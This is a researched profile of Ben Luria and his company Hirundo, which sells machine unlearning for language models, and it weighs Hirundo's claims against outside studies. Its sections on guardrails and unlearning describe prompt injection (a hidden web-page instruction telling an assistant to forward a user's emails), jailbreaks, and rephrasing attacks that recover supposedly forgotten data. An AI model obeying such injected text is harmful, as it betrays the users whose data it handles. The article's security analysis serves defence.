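# Ben Luria: career and the founding and leadership of Hirundo

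## Who is Ben Luria, and what did Luria do before Hirundo?

Ben Luria is an Israeli entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hirundo, which he co-founded in 2023. Hirundo sells machine unlearning software, which removes unwanted data or behaviour from an artificial intelligence (AI) model after it has been trained. In *5 Q’s with Ben Luria, CEO of Hirundo* (Kertai, 2025), Luria said the product is most valuable to businesses that run high-risk or regulated AI systems, and to AI laboratories that spend a lot of time fixing their models after training.

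Before Hirundo, Luria studied sociology and political science, planned strategy for the Israeli army, took a master's degree at Oxford, and started a nonprofit and a finance app. He is not an engineer, and told Koetsier in the podcast interview *Machine unlearning* that he came "from a less technical background, which surprises people".

### What machine unlearning is

Hirundo works mainly on large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To answer a question, a computer combines the words of the question with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next word. During training, a program sets the weights by having the model predict the next word of a passage, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights slightly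 to reduce it. The program repeats this with an enormous number of other passages.

A trained model is hard to correct because training on a passage shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, and other passages shift the same weights before and after it. An engineer can remove a customer's address from a database by deleting one row, but a model trained on the address has no such row to delete.

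The sure remedy is to remove the passage from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Hirundo wrote in a 2025 text for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, that this can take months. Koetsier writes that it takes weeks and costs perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

Machine unlearning removes chosen data or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes the goal as removing all trace of a person or data point without affecting the system's performance. Preserving performance is the hard part. Scrambling a model's weights would erase the unwanted data, but it would also destroy the model's other abilities.

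### Degrees and army service

Luria began academic study at 15, according to *Ben Luria*, the official biography from the Rhodes Trust, which runs the Rhodes Scholarships. In Tel Aviv University's 2019 interview *TAU's Ben Luria is one of the first Israeli Rhodes Scholars*, he recalled taking courses at the Open University of Israel out of personal interest while still at high school. The courses grew into a BA in sociology and media, for which he researched youth crime prevention and how Israeli media represent minorities.

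Luria then took an MA in political science at Tel Aviv University, in a programme on security and diplomacy. He studied the security doctrines of the Persian Gulf states towards Iran. He also worked on relations between China and the United States, a field then new to him, and credited a lecturer, Yoram Evron, with helping him enter it. He finished both degrees magna cum laude.

Luria was an officer in the Israel Defense Forces, working in strategic planning, foreign relations and public relations, and left with the rank of captain. In a student profile for Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, he wrote that he had been vice head of the US-Israel Strategic Planning Desk and that in previous years he had "dealt mostly with defence policymaking". The Rhodes Trust confirms his rank and field of work but does not mention the desk.

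Exact years are not available for any of this. Luria had completed the MA by January 2019, the date on Tel Aviv University's interview. The degree may well have overlapped with the army service, since Luria said in the interview that it was valuable to have a framework for learning "besides the professional one".

### One of the first six Israeli Rhodes Scholars

Luria is a Rhodes Scholar from the class of 2019 and was a member of St John's College, Oxford. The scholarship pays for postgraduate study at Oxford, including tuition, housing and a living stipend. People who introduce him in connection with Hirundo tend to mention the scholarship first. *Ben Luria*, a speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris, describes him as "one of Israel’s first Rhodes Scholars", and Schenker's *Startup Of The Week*, a press profile of Hirundo, uses nearly the same words.

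The description is accurate, but "first" covers three years of awards. The scholarship programme dates from 1902, but for most of its history it had no places for Israel. The Rhodes Trust's *The Rhodes Scholarships for Israel* records that the Trust announced the Israeli scholarship in 2016, with two places a year, and that the first holders arrived in October 2017. They were Nadav Lidor and Maayan Roichman. About a hundred people had applied, according to Zeveloff's *2 Israelis Awarded Rhodes Scholarships In First*. Stanford University's *Stanford alumnus awarded 2017 Rhodes Scholarship* (2016) announced Lidor's award in November 2016, so the selectors must have made their choice by then. If the Trust kept to the same calendar, it chose Luria in late 2018, and he started at Oxford in the autumn of 2019.

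Two more Israelis, Lian Ryan-Hume and Yotam Vaknin, were elected Rhodes Scholars for 2018, between the first Israeli class and Luria's (Rhodes Trust, *Lian Ryan-Hume*; Rhodes Trust, *Yotam Vaknin*). The other Israeli in Luria's class was Lamma Mansour, a researcher on Palestinian society inside Israel (Rhodes Trust, *Lamma Mansour*). Luria was therefore one of the first six Israeli scholars, in the third class. The Jerusalem Post's *Oxford University to award two Israeli students the Rhodes Scholarship*, published before the fourth round, gives the same total. Anat Peled was selected in that round in November 2019 (The Stanford Daily, *Anat Peled ’20 named Rhodes Scholar, hopes to foster unity through language*, 2019).

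The Jerusalem Post also lists Nadine Baudot-Trajtenberg, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Israel, among past Israeli winners. She received the scholarship about thirty years earlier, when Israel had no places, so she presumably won it through another country. Tel Aviv University said that few Israelis had received the honour in the scholarship's 116 years, without mentioning the main reason, that Israel had no places of its own for about 114 of them. Luria's award is still impressive, since the odds were about one in fifty if later rounds drew a field similar to the first year's.

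### Plans without AI

Three statements from around the time of the scholarship show what Luria meant to do with it, and AI is in none of them.

According to his Rhodes Trust biography, Luria intended to look for ways to build partnerships between population groups in Israel and to promote an inclusive and diverse society. His Blavatnik School profile reports that he saw populism, radicalism and a loss of public trust in Israel and elsewhere, and thought that education in public policy could help to reverse them. He wanted to move from defence to improving social and welfare policy and repairing trust in the political system. When Tel Aviv University asked where he saw himself in ten years, he said he hoped to be in a position of influence serving his own society, which might be in public life, the nonprofit sector or "social entrepreneurship".

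This calls for some caution, because applicants for this scholarship have good reason to talk this way. Doron Weber, the Rhodes Trust's national secretary for Israel, told The Jerusalem Post that candidates "must express an interest in public service". An applicant who privately hoped to start a technology company might not have mentioned it.

But an interest in AI would not have hurt a candidate's chances. Lidor had gone to Oxford for a research degree in computer science, and The Jerusalem Post described him as working to advance AI within British government offices. A candidate who wanted to combine AI with public service could have cited him as a recent example. Luria did not present himself that way, most likely because in 2019 he was not thinking about AI as a career.

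### Oxford and the COVID-19 tracker

The Blavatnik School's profile shows that Luria studied there but does not name his degree. The Org's *Ben Luria*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists the degree as a master's in public policy.

The pandemic reached Britain during his first year. On 25 March 2020 the school launched the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a public database of what governments were doing about the virus. It started with data from 73 countries (University of Oxford, *Oxford University launches world’s first COVID-19 government response tracker*, 2020). By November it covered more than 185, according to the project's working paper, *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Angrist and colleagues, 2020).

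That paper lists Luria as a member of the data collection team. The team, mostly Oxford students, alumni and staff, worked by hand, searching news articles and government announcements for policies on 19 indicators, such as school closures, limits on gatherings, testing and income support. For most indicators, a team member then chose a number from a fixed scale and saved the source so that others could check the choice.

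School closure, for instance, runs from 0 (no measures) to 3 (all levels of school must close). A national order to close only some levels counts as 2. The project converts this to a score out of 100, so 2 out of 3 becomes 66.7. If the order applies only to one region, the project first subtracts half a point, which lowers the score to 50. The tracker's indices are averages of these scores, and include a "stringency index" of nine indicators for comparing lockdowns between countries. Hale and colleagues warn against reading the indices as a measure of whether a policy was appropriate or effective.

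The working paper shows that Luria helped collect the data, but it is hard to tell how much he did. The list has several hundred names in alphabetical order, without roles or hours, and he is not one of the paper's eleven authors. The Org, a directory, gives his title on the tracker as policy analyst. That may be right, since reading and classifying policies is a kind of analysis, but the directory is the only source for it.

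The Org also lists a post as Visiting Fellow for Innovation and Public Policy at the Blavatnik School. The RAISE Summit biography mentions the fellowship, and Luria told Koetsier that he had "researched at Oxford in public policy and innovation". None of these sources gives the fellowship's dates, its subject or anything he published from it. The school's page on Luria is a student profile and does not mention a fellowship. He probably held it, since a false claim to an Oxford post would be easy to expose, but the evidence comes from Luria himself and from biographies that speakers and executives usually supply themselves.

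### ScholarsIL and Worqly

The two ventures that came out of this period were closer to the social entrepreneurship Luria had talked about in 2019 than to a career in AI.

ScholarsIL is a nonprofit that aims to help young Israelis enter universities abroad, a route Luria had just taken himself. The Org lists him as its founder and chairman. Another RAISE Summit speaker page, also titled *Ben Luria*, lists him as ScholarsIL's chief executive and co-founder and describes its purpose as equity in higher education. The accounts differ on whether he founded it alone. Neither gives a founding date or the number of students helped, so they are not enough to judge what ScholarsIL achieved.

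Worqly is better documented. It was a mobile app for self-employed people in Israel, and Startupim's *Worqly*, an entry in a directory of Israeli startups, dates its founding to 2021. The app let users register with the state online as either "exempt" or "licensed" dealers, the two categories that Israeli tax law uses for small traders, depending on whether they must charge value added tax. As money came in, it also showed users how much to set aside for taxes, social security and retirement. Employers normally calculate this for their staff, but freelancers have to do it themselves, and those who get it wrong may have already spent the money when the tax bill comes.

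Startupim lists Worqly with one to ten staff and a single early funding round of undisclosed size. It dates the company's closure to March 2023, about two years after it began, and gives no reason.

Startupim does not list Worqly's founders. The Org and the RAISE Summit biographies describe Luria as the company's co-founder and chief executive. There is no particular reason to doubt this, though the sources' agreement adds little evidence if they all derive from text that Luria supplied.

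RAISE Summit's biography calls Worqly an "award-winning impact fintech startup", where "impact" means that a business aims for social benefit as well as profit. It does not identify the award, its giver or the year, and neither The Org nor Startupim mentions one. "Award-winning" is best left out of an account of Luria's career until someone identifies the award.

Worqly gave Luria experience of running a technology company, though the company closed. Startupim's *Hirundo* dates the founding of Hirundo to May 2023, two months after the Worqly app shut down.

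## How did Luria come to co-found Hirundo, and how has it grown?

Luria started Hirundo with two computer scientists from the Technion, a leading technical university in Israel. Oded Shmueli, an emeritus professor, is the company's chief scientist, and Michael Leybovich is its chief technology officer. Hirundo says it was founded in 2023, and Startupim, which reproduces data from Israel's companies register, lists its incorporation date as 16 May of that year.

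It is unclear how Luria met the other two. In his interview with Koetsier, he introduced them and explained at length why AI models need to forget, but he did not say how the three came together or which of them proposed unlearning. The subject does not come up in his interview with Kertai either. Hirundo was founded only two months after Worqly closed, so Luria may have been talking to his future partners before the closure.

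Shmueli and Leybovich, at least, already knew each other well. They presented a joint paper at a database workshop in August 2020 and published several more over the next two years, none of them with Luria. The evidence doesn't show whether he joined an existing research partnership or went looking for one.

### What each founder brought

Shmueli is a former dean of computer science and executive vice president of the Technion. Luria told Koetsier that Shmueli began working on AI in the late 1980s and had nearly 65 US patents. One patent from 2021, shared with Rajesh Bordawekar, covers ways to query data collections with AI.

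Leybovich did research at the Technion and, according to Luria, was an award-winning research and development officer for the Israeli government. Hirundo also calls him award-winning in its publicity but does not name the award.

Luria, who has the "less technical background", described himself to Koetsier as "the pretty face of the company". He said his own background was not enough to deliver the technology, and credited Shmueli, Leybovich and a team of researchers with PhDs. As Hirundo's public face, he gave a keynote at the RAISE conference in Paris in April 2024, spoke to the World Intellectual Property Organization a year later, and has promoted unlearning on podcasts, including *Teaching AI How to Forget* with Lorica.

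### From tracing data to removing it

The two scientists' joint papers are about data lineage, or tracing which data produced a given result. In *ML Based Lineage in Databases* (2021), Leybovich and Shmueli define the lineage of a database row as the collection of rows whose existence led to it. In one of their examples, a program takes customers' names from a table of orders, calculates a profile of each customer, and stores the profiles in another table to use for recommendations. The lineage of each profile therefore includes rows from the orders table.

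A complete record of this ancestry soon becomes unwieldy, because each new row's record includes the history of every row it came from. Leybovich and Shmueli replace the full record with an approximation of limited size. Their software first converts the text of each row into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the meaning of the words. When a query produces a new row, the software calculates vectors for it from those of its source rows. It averages the vectors of two source rows if the query required both, and keeps the vectors of both if either row would have been enough.

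Each row has a maximum number of vectors. In the paper's example, the maximum is three, but combining two rows produces four: (−1, 0.5), (1, 1), (−0.5, 1) and (0, −1). The software groups the two that are close together, (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and replaces them with their average, (−0.75, 0.75). This limits storage but loses some detail.

To find out where a row came from, the software compares its vectors with those of other rows and lists the most similar ones. For two rows with sets of vectors A and B, the score is:

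$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{w_{\max}\cdot\max(ps)+w_{\text{avg}}\cdot\text{avg}(ps)}{w_{\max}+w_{\text{avg}}}$$

Here *ps* is the set of similarities between each vector in A and each vector in B. The user chooses the two *w* values, which determine how much the best-matching pair counts compared with the average over all pairs.

Comparing sets of vectors across a large database is slow, and Leybovich and Shmueli worked on making it practical in *Efficient Approximate Search for Sets of Vectors* (2021). *Towards practical approximate lineage* (2022), which appeared eleven months before Hirundo was incorporated, refined the method with information such as when each row was created. In tests against exact lineage records, the most accurate version kept separate vectors for each column of a table.

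Tracing matters for removal because deleting data does not delete what was derived from it. If a customer asks a shop to erase their order history, the shop can delete the orders but still have a profile calculated from them. Tracing the data's lineage shows that the profile also needs to be deleted. For an AI model, the equivalent is tracing which training examples caused a bad answer and which weights carry their influence. Luria told Koetsier that Hirundo's process likewise starts with detection, before changing the model.

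The database method does not carry over directly to trained models. A query is a distinct operation, so software can update the lineage each time one runs. In a trained model, many passages affect the same weights, so the influence of each is much harder to trace or remove. The papers show that Shmueli and Leybovich had relevant expertise in tracing data, but not that they could already remove it from a trained model.

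### Was Hirundo the first unlearning startup?

Machine unlearning is older than Hirundo. Researchers usually trace the field's name to Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang's paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Their method applies to models that depend on the training data only through sums. A simple spam filter, for example, can work from counts of how often each word appears in spam. To make it forget an email, a program subtracts that email's words from the counts and recalculates. A large language model has no such counts, which is one reason the problem remained unsolved.

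Much of the early research responded to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, which lets people ask companies to erase their data. IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content* describes IBM, Google and Microsoft as trying to get unlearning ready for practical use. Luria told Koetsier that academics and big technology companies had been working on the subject for about ten years.

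Hirundo was less careful in its funding announcement of June 2025, where it called itself "the first startup in the world to offer an unlearning solution" and said that it was "pioneering the concept of 'making AI forget'". The second claim is wrong, because Cao and Yang had the concept eight years before the company existed and used a similar phrase in their paper's title.

Two months earlier, Luria made a narrower claim in *Machine Unlearning/Making AI Forget*, the outline of his talk to the World Intellectual Property Organization. He called Hirundo the first company to offer an "enterprise-grade" unlearning product and described unlearning as an evolving field of research (Luria, 2025). The narrower claim is easier to defend, partly because "enterprise-grade" has no fixed meaning, so a company can always argue that an earlier product did not qualify.

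It is harder to tell whether another startup sold unlearning before Hirundo. CTech's *Hirundo raises $8M in Seed funding to help AI forget its mistakes* describes the company as a pioneer, and SiliconANGLE's *Hirundo raises $8M to try to make AI forget the bad data* (2025) says its methods appear to be entirely novel, but neither compares Hirundo with other startups. Hirundo was probably among the first companies to sell unlearning as a product, but the claim that it was the very first rests on the company's own word.

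### From faulty data to faulty behaviour

The Org describes Hirundo as a "stealth-mode" startup, one that does not yet publicise its product, so its biography of Luria must date from the company's early days. Startupim describes a business focused on training data: reducing the amount a model needs, finding the causes of wrong predictions, and removing problematic data without full retraining. This undated description is probably also early, since Hirundo's later publicity has a different emphasis. Of Hirundo's products, the one Startupim describes is the closest to the founders' research on lineage. A developer could use it to trace a model's strange mistake to the training examples behind it, which might turn out to be mislabelled.

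Hirundo continued this line of work. Its website still had a "Data QA" page in November 2026, though it also listed offerings for security teams and AI laboratories.

By the spring of 2024 Luria was presenting Hirundo as an unlearning company. Schenker reported that the company split its headquarters between Tel Aviv and London. Luria's pitch was mostly about unwanted data, such as inaccurate or "poisoned" records, copyrighted works, and personal information that people had a right to have erased.

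A year later, the company's June 2025 announcement emphasised model behaviour. It put hallucinations (confident answers that are false or have no basis), bias and security weaknesses first, and confidential data further down. The new emphasis probably enlarged the company's market, because almost any business that uses a language model has to worry about false answers, while only some need to delete specific records from one.

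### Funding and staff

Hirundo's first large investment was an $8 million seed round. Luria gave the news to Axios, which called the company's product a "forget-it pill" for AI models, and Hirundo formally announced the round on 9 June 2025. Maverick Ventures Israel led the round, and the other five investors were Plug and Play Tech Center, AI.FUND, Tachles VC, SuperSeed and Alpha Intelligence Capital.

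The directory Startupim puts Hirundo's total funding at $9.7 million over two rounds, which implies that it raised about $1.7 million before its $8 million seed round. The total may not be exact, because Startupim counts four investors across both rounds while Hirundo names six in the seed round alone. There is no sign of a larger round since. Hirundo still reported $8 million in seed funding in March 2026, and Startupim's entry, updated that July, dates the latest investment to June 2025.

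The companies register also shows a charge on Hirundo from February 2026. A charge gives a creditor a claim on a company's assets, usually as security for a loan or bank facility, and is ordinary for a young company. The entry does not list the creditor or the amount.

Hirundo had 16 employees in September 2026, according to Startupim, which lists Tel Aviv as the headquarters and London as a second office. Without an earlier headcount, the staff's growth rate can't be calculated. Hirundo also reported eight US patent filings by March 2026. These are applications, so they are some evidence of the company's research effort but don't show that an examiner has accepted the inventions.

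### The RAISE prize

A month after the seed announcement, Hirundo won the startup competition at the RAISE Summit in Paris. The competition drew about 1,100 applicants, according to Hirundo's press release of 16 July 2025. Ten of them pitched to judges, and three reached the final on 9 July, where Hirundo beat Neuralk AI and pyannoteAI.

Laura Modiano of OpenAI and Cyrille Saint Olive of Google helped judge the round of ten. Serge Lemonde of Nvidia and two investors, Julien Bek of Sequoia Capital and Julien Codorniou of 20VC, judged the final. The release advertises a panel from OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Sequoia, though these judges did not all sit together.

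The prize shows that experienced people found the company promising after a pitch and a stage demonstration. Hirundo does not report any independent testing of the software as part of the contest, so the prize is better evidence of Luria's ability to present the company than of how well unlearning works.

### Pilots, customers and AI laboratories

At the time of the seed round, Hirundo said it was running pilots with multinational corporations and government agencies. Pilots are often small and sometimes unpaid, and many never lead to a contract. CTech and SiliconANGLE reported that the pilots were in finance, healthcare and defence. Neither outlet named any participants, nor did Hirundo in its press releases that summer.

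By March 2026 the company was describing itself as "trusted by leading defense, government, and enterprise organizations". It may have moved beyond pilots, but "trusted by" is a marketing phrase that can cover a paying customer, a former customer or an organisation that ran a trial. Hirundo's revenue or number of paid contracts would be much more informative, but neither figure is public.

Hirundo's software changes a model's weights, so it needs access to them. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama, but only the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude have access to those models' weights, so Hirundo would need their cooperation. Hirundo said in June 2025 that it would "soon" support these closed models, but Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that their makers might not want to give a third party access. He also asked who would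 decide what a model should unlearn.

Luria told Kertai in August 2025 that "we also work with frontier AI labs", meaning the developers of the most advanced models. But when Koetsier asked whether Hirundo was helping companies like OpenAI and Google, Luria replied that it was "having conversations with most of the big AI labs", and mentioned presenting a case study to one of them. Both are typical of a company trying to make a sale. Luria may have been referring to a confidential agreement when he spoke to Kertai, but he named no laboratory in either interview, and none counts as a confirmed customer.

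Perplexity and Cloudflare are not necessarily Hirundo clients either, although both appear in the title of a Hirundo blog post, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026). Hirundo released altered versions of both companies' models as part of its work on Chinese AI.

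## What does Luria claim for machine unlearning, and what supports it?

Luria's main argument is that businesses rely too much on guardrails, the filters outside a model that block unwanted inputs or outputs. A guardrail leaves the model unchanged, so a request worded in a way the filter misses reaches the model with all its faults. Luria told Kertai that guardrails act like "external firewalls that can be bypassed". He wants developers to remove the faults from the model's weights as well.

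One example is prompt injection, where text in a model's input makes it disobey its operator's instructions. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page for an AI assistant to forward its user's emails. A filter can catch familiar wordings of that instruction, but the attacker can always reword it.

Luria told Koetsier that enterprises should still use guardrails, and that attacks which get past this "outside fence" could still fail at the model. If a filter stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and half of the remaining 100 work on the model, 50 succeed. If unlearning makes the model 90% less vulnerable to each attack, only five do. This assumes that unlearning works as well against attacks that get past the filter as it does against others. It may not, since an attack unusual enough to get past a filter may also be unlike the ones Hirundo used to find the weakness.

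Luria also concedes that unlearning is imperfect. "We don't guarantee 100%, especially with behaviors," he told Koetsier, adding that there would always be edge cases.

### Detection, isolation and remediation

Luria told Koetsier that Hirundo's process has three stages. In the detection stage, the customer chooses an unwanted tendency, such as bias about age or race, or supplies the personal data to be removed from the model. Hirundo's software then looks for directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to the tendency, or for the particular weights that represent the data.

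These representations are long lists of numbers that the model calculates at each step of processing text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a tendency may correspond to a direction in that space. A common way to find the direction is to run the model on prompts where it follows an injected instruction and on similar prompts where it doesn't, average the representations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

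Isolation, the second stage, separates what the customer wants to remove from what the model still needs. Luria said other unlearning methods often remove too much, leaving a model that ignores instructions or refuses reasonable questions. Prompt injection is a hard case because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. Hirundo acknowledged this in a May 2026 press release but said it had preserved the general ability to follow instructions.

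The last stage, remediation, changes the model, either by editing the weights or by steering it away from the unwanted direction. SecurityWeek gives a similar account of the steering. Luria did not tell Koetsier what calculation Hirundo uses, but a simple version is:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

Here *h* is a representation and *r* is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The formula calculates how far *h* extends along *r* and subtracts that part. If *h* is (5, 0) and *r* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h* extends 3 units along *r*, and subtracting that part leaves (3.2, −2.4). An engineer can build this subtraction into the weights, which makes the change permanent.

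### Removing data and removing a tendency

Luria uses "unlearning" for both removing data and removing tendencies, but success means something different in each case. For data, the ideal is a model that never saw it:

$$U(A(D),F)\approx A(D\setminus F)$$

After unlearning, a model should behave as if it had been trained on all of its original data except the part to be forgotten. With a small model, researchers can check this by training another model without that part and comparing the two.

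A tendency, such as following prompt injections, usually has no equivalent of *F*. It doesn't come from any particular file, so there is no obvious set of passages to leave out. Developers instead count how often the model shows the tendency on a set of test prompts before and after the change.

A good result on that kind of test does not show that data is gone. A developer could steer a model until it refuses every request for home addresses in the test, while the weights still hold the addresses and a different question might get them out. A shop that wants a more reliable chatbot may not care whether an unwanted behavior is gone or just suppressed, as long as it stays rare, but the difference matters much more to a person with a legal right to have their data erased.

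Luria told the World Intellectual Property Organization that AI developers would ideally leave copyrighted works out of their training data, but that most companies preferred to fix problems after someone flagged them. He proposes unlearning as the fix, and for copyright it has to meet the stricter standard.

### The figures

Hirundo's claims have become more specific over time. The most detailed are in a March 2026 press release, where Hirundo reported results for three open-weight models.

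| Date | Claim | Model and test, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Data removal at under 5% of the time and cost of retraining | – | Schenker |
| June 2025 | 55% fewer hallucinations, 70% less bias | – | Hirundo's funding announcement |
| August 2025 | Up to 85% fewer jailbreak vulnerabilities, over 55% fewer hallucinations and biased responses | – | Kertai |
| By March 2026 | Under an hour on one GPU | Models below 20 billion parameters | Koetsier |
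| By March 2026 | 90.8% fewer successful prompt injections | Gemma 3 12B, PurpleLlama | Koetsier; Hirundo |
| March 2026 | 60% fewer successful prompt injections, 43% less bias | GPT-OSS, PurpleLlama and BBQ | Hirundo |
| March 2026 | 53% less bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Hirundo |
| May 2026 | 74.47% fewer successful prompt injections | Gemma 4 E4B, PurpleLlama | Hirundo |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. PurpleLlama is a set of security tests from Meta, and BBQ is a set of questions that reveal social stereotypes. Parameters are roughly weights, and a GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models.

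Koetsier's interview is undated, but a copy of Koetsier's episode listing shows it was out by 22 March 2026. Luria gave the 90.8% figure there without naming the model. The March press release gives the same figure for Google's Gemma 3 12B, so he was almost certainly describing that test. The interview's transcript is not fully reliable, since it gives Oded Shmueli's name as "Roded Sharan". It also lists GPT-4o among the models Hirundo has tested, which may be a mishearing of GPT-OSS, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights.

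The claim about cost has grown the most, though the later version doesn't contradict the earlier one. Five per cent of a retraining bill of tens of millions of dollars could still be a million dollars or more, whereas an hour on one GPU costs a few dollars.

The percentages are relative reductions, so they are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Hirundo's figures for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, are more useful because they include the final rate. After unlearning, 4.78% of attacks succeeded, and the 74.47% reduction implies that about 18.7% had succeeded before.

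It gives less support to the release's headline claim that the altered model beats models 170 times its size on security. Of the attacks, 73.33% succeeded against the largest of those models, a version of DeepSeek, compared with about 18.7% against Google's original model. Google's model was therefore already far more secure than DeepSeek's before Hirundo altered it.

In the subheading of its March release, Hirundo advertises a 95% reduction in bias, but the results it lists are 43% and 53%. It also says that newer Nvidia hardware cut the processing time from an hour to 17 minutes and calls this "more than 5x faster", but the ratio is about 3.5.

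Hirundo ran these tests itself and chose the models, the settings and which results to publish. The tests were therefore not independent, even though Hirundo used Nvidia's evaluation software and calls it an "independent" layer of measurement. Google DeepMind featured the altered Gemma 4 in its showcase of Gemma projects. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, called this an endorsement of novelty, not a technical evaluation, and reported that no technical paper or outside test supported the Gemma 4 claims.

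Others can, however, check Hirundo's prompt injection figures. The company published the weights of the altered Gemma 4, and had already released an altered OpenAI model, *gpt-oss-20b-prompt-injection-reduced*, in 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the originals and the altered versions on the same attacks. This makes the figures more credible than Hirundo's older ones, for which it named no model.

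Resisting a fixed set of attacks is still easier than resisting a determined attacker. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have access to the model and adapt to the unlearning method. Luria complains that people find ways around guardrails, and the same could be true of unlearning.

The hallucination figures also cover a narrower range of errors than they may seem to. Luria reserves "hallucination" for cases where a model confidently fills a gap. He told Koetsier that a model that repeats an error from its training data is inaccurate, not hallucinating. Hirundo tries to reduce that overconfidence without teaching the model new facts, so a model with wrong information would still give wrong answers.

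None of the percentages measures whether a model has lost particular data. The 2024 claim is about data, but it covers the cost of removing the data, not how thoroughly it is removed.

### Can forgotten information come back?

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested other methods of removing data, but not Hirundo's product. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used invented facts so that the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned and where. Microsoft Research published a summary, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

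The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. It then used six unlearning methods to make the model forget two, ten or twenty of these authors. Two methods worked through the model's input without changing its weights. Of the four that changed the weights, NPO and SimNPO penalise the original answers, AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the facts.

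The team used ordinary questions to measure how closely each model resembled one that had never seen the forgotten authors, with 1 as the best possible score. Three of the weight-changing methods scored above 0.9 every time. The scores of the two input-based methods fell almost to zero as the number of authors grew, so the team left those methods out of the next test.

That test covered the 40 questions about two authors the model was meant to forget. A second AI model rephrased each question in eight styles to try to draw out the answer, and a third judged whether the reply revealed it.

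| Method | Resemblance to a model that never saw the data | Attempts that recovered information |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO looked almost perfect in the ordinary test, but about three-quarters of the attempts against it succeeded. RMU, the closest of the four to the steering Luria describes, did worst, though Hirundo uses steering for tendencies, not facts.

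The exact percentages are uncertain. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model never trained on the two authors. Such a model would sometimes guess correctly, for instance about an author's gender, so the rate for perfect forgetting would not be zero. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts, although the team used a different measure for those.

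Other studies found similar results, so this one is unlikely to be just a product of one small model and an unreliable judge. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues reported in *Leak@$k$*, at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. Researchers often test only a model's single most probable answer, but chatbots usually choose among probable words at random, so their answers vary. If each answer has a 5% chance of revealing a secret, 50 answers have about a 92% chance of revealing it at least once. Anthropic researchers found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the cybersecurity questions whose answers they had known before, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

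Luria could fairly say that these studies support him, since he told Koetsier that existing research sometimes "doesn't actually remove what you want to remove", and presented Hirundo as the company that had solved the problem. But the studies also show that a method can do very well in ordinary tests and still leave the information in place. Hirundo could make a much stronger case by running the same kind of recovery test on its own data removal, with a model never trained on the data for comparison.

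### Will unlearning be standard by 2030?

Luria told Koetsier that by 2030 unlearning would be "such an obvious standard" that people would wonder how AI had ever done without it. He has an obvious interest in saying so. In the same answer, he said he was there to "build a unicorn", a startup worth at least a billion dollars.

The prediction is more plausible for removing tendencies, such as giving false answers, than for removing data. A bank can count a model's false answers about its own documents before and after unlearning, and buy the product if the improvement is worth the price, but it cannot easily check that a customer's records are gone from the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that no standard test reliably distinguishes a model that has forgotten information from one that is only suppressing it. A regulator would need such a test before accepting unlearning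 as proof of deletion.

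## Why did Hirundo turn to Chinese AI models in 2026, and what did it show?

In October 2026 Hirundo began releasing altered versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The alteration, which Hirundo calls Westernization, uses behavioural unlearning to remove a model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from its weights.

Hirundo turned to Chinese models because Western companies now build products on them, Luria wrote in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, a study he published on Hirundo's blog on 21 October 2026. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes legal software, built models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Luria added that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing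 AI models, and that US House committees are investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models.

He is right that the models are widespread. By August, Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, more than Meta's or Google's models, and developers had made over 300,000 derivatives of it, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same model many times, but the number of derivatives is stronger evidence of wide use.

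Hirundo probably has a commercial reason too. It can alter only open-weight models without the maker's help, and many of the strongest of these are Chinese. A Western company that wants to run its own model may therefore prefer a Chinese one but worry about its origin, which makes the company a potential customer for Hirundo.

### Censorship in Qwen

Hirundo's first result came earlier in October and concerned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model. On CCPC-500, a 500-question test that Hirundo wrote, 89.8% of the model's answers on politically sensitive topics were censored or followed the party's line. Luria reports that the figure fell to 2.8% after Westernization.

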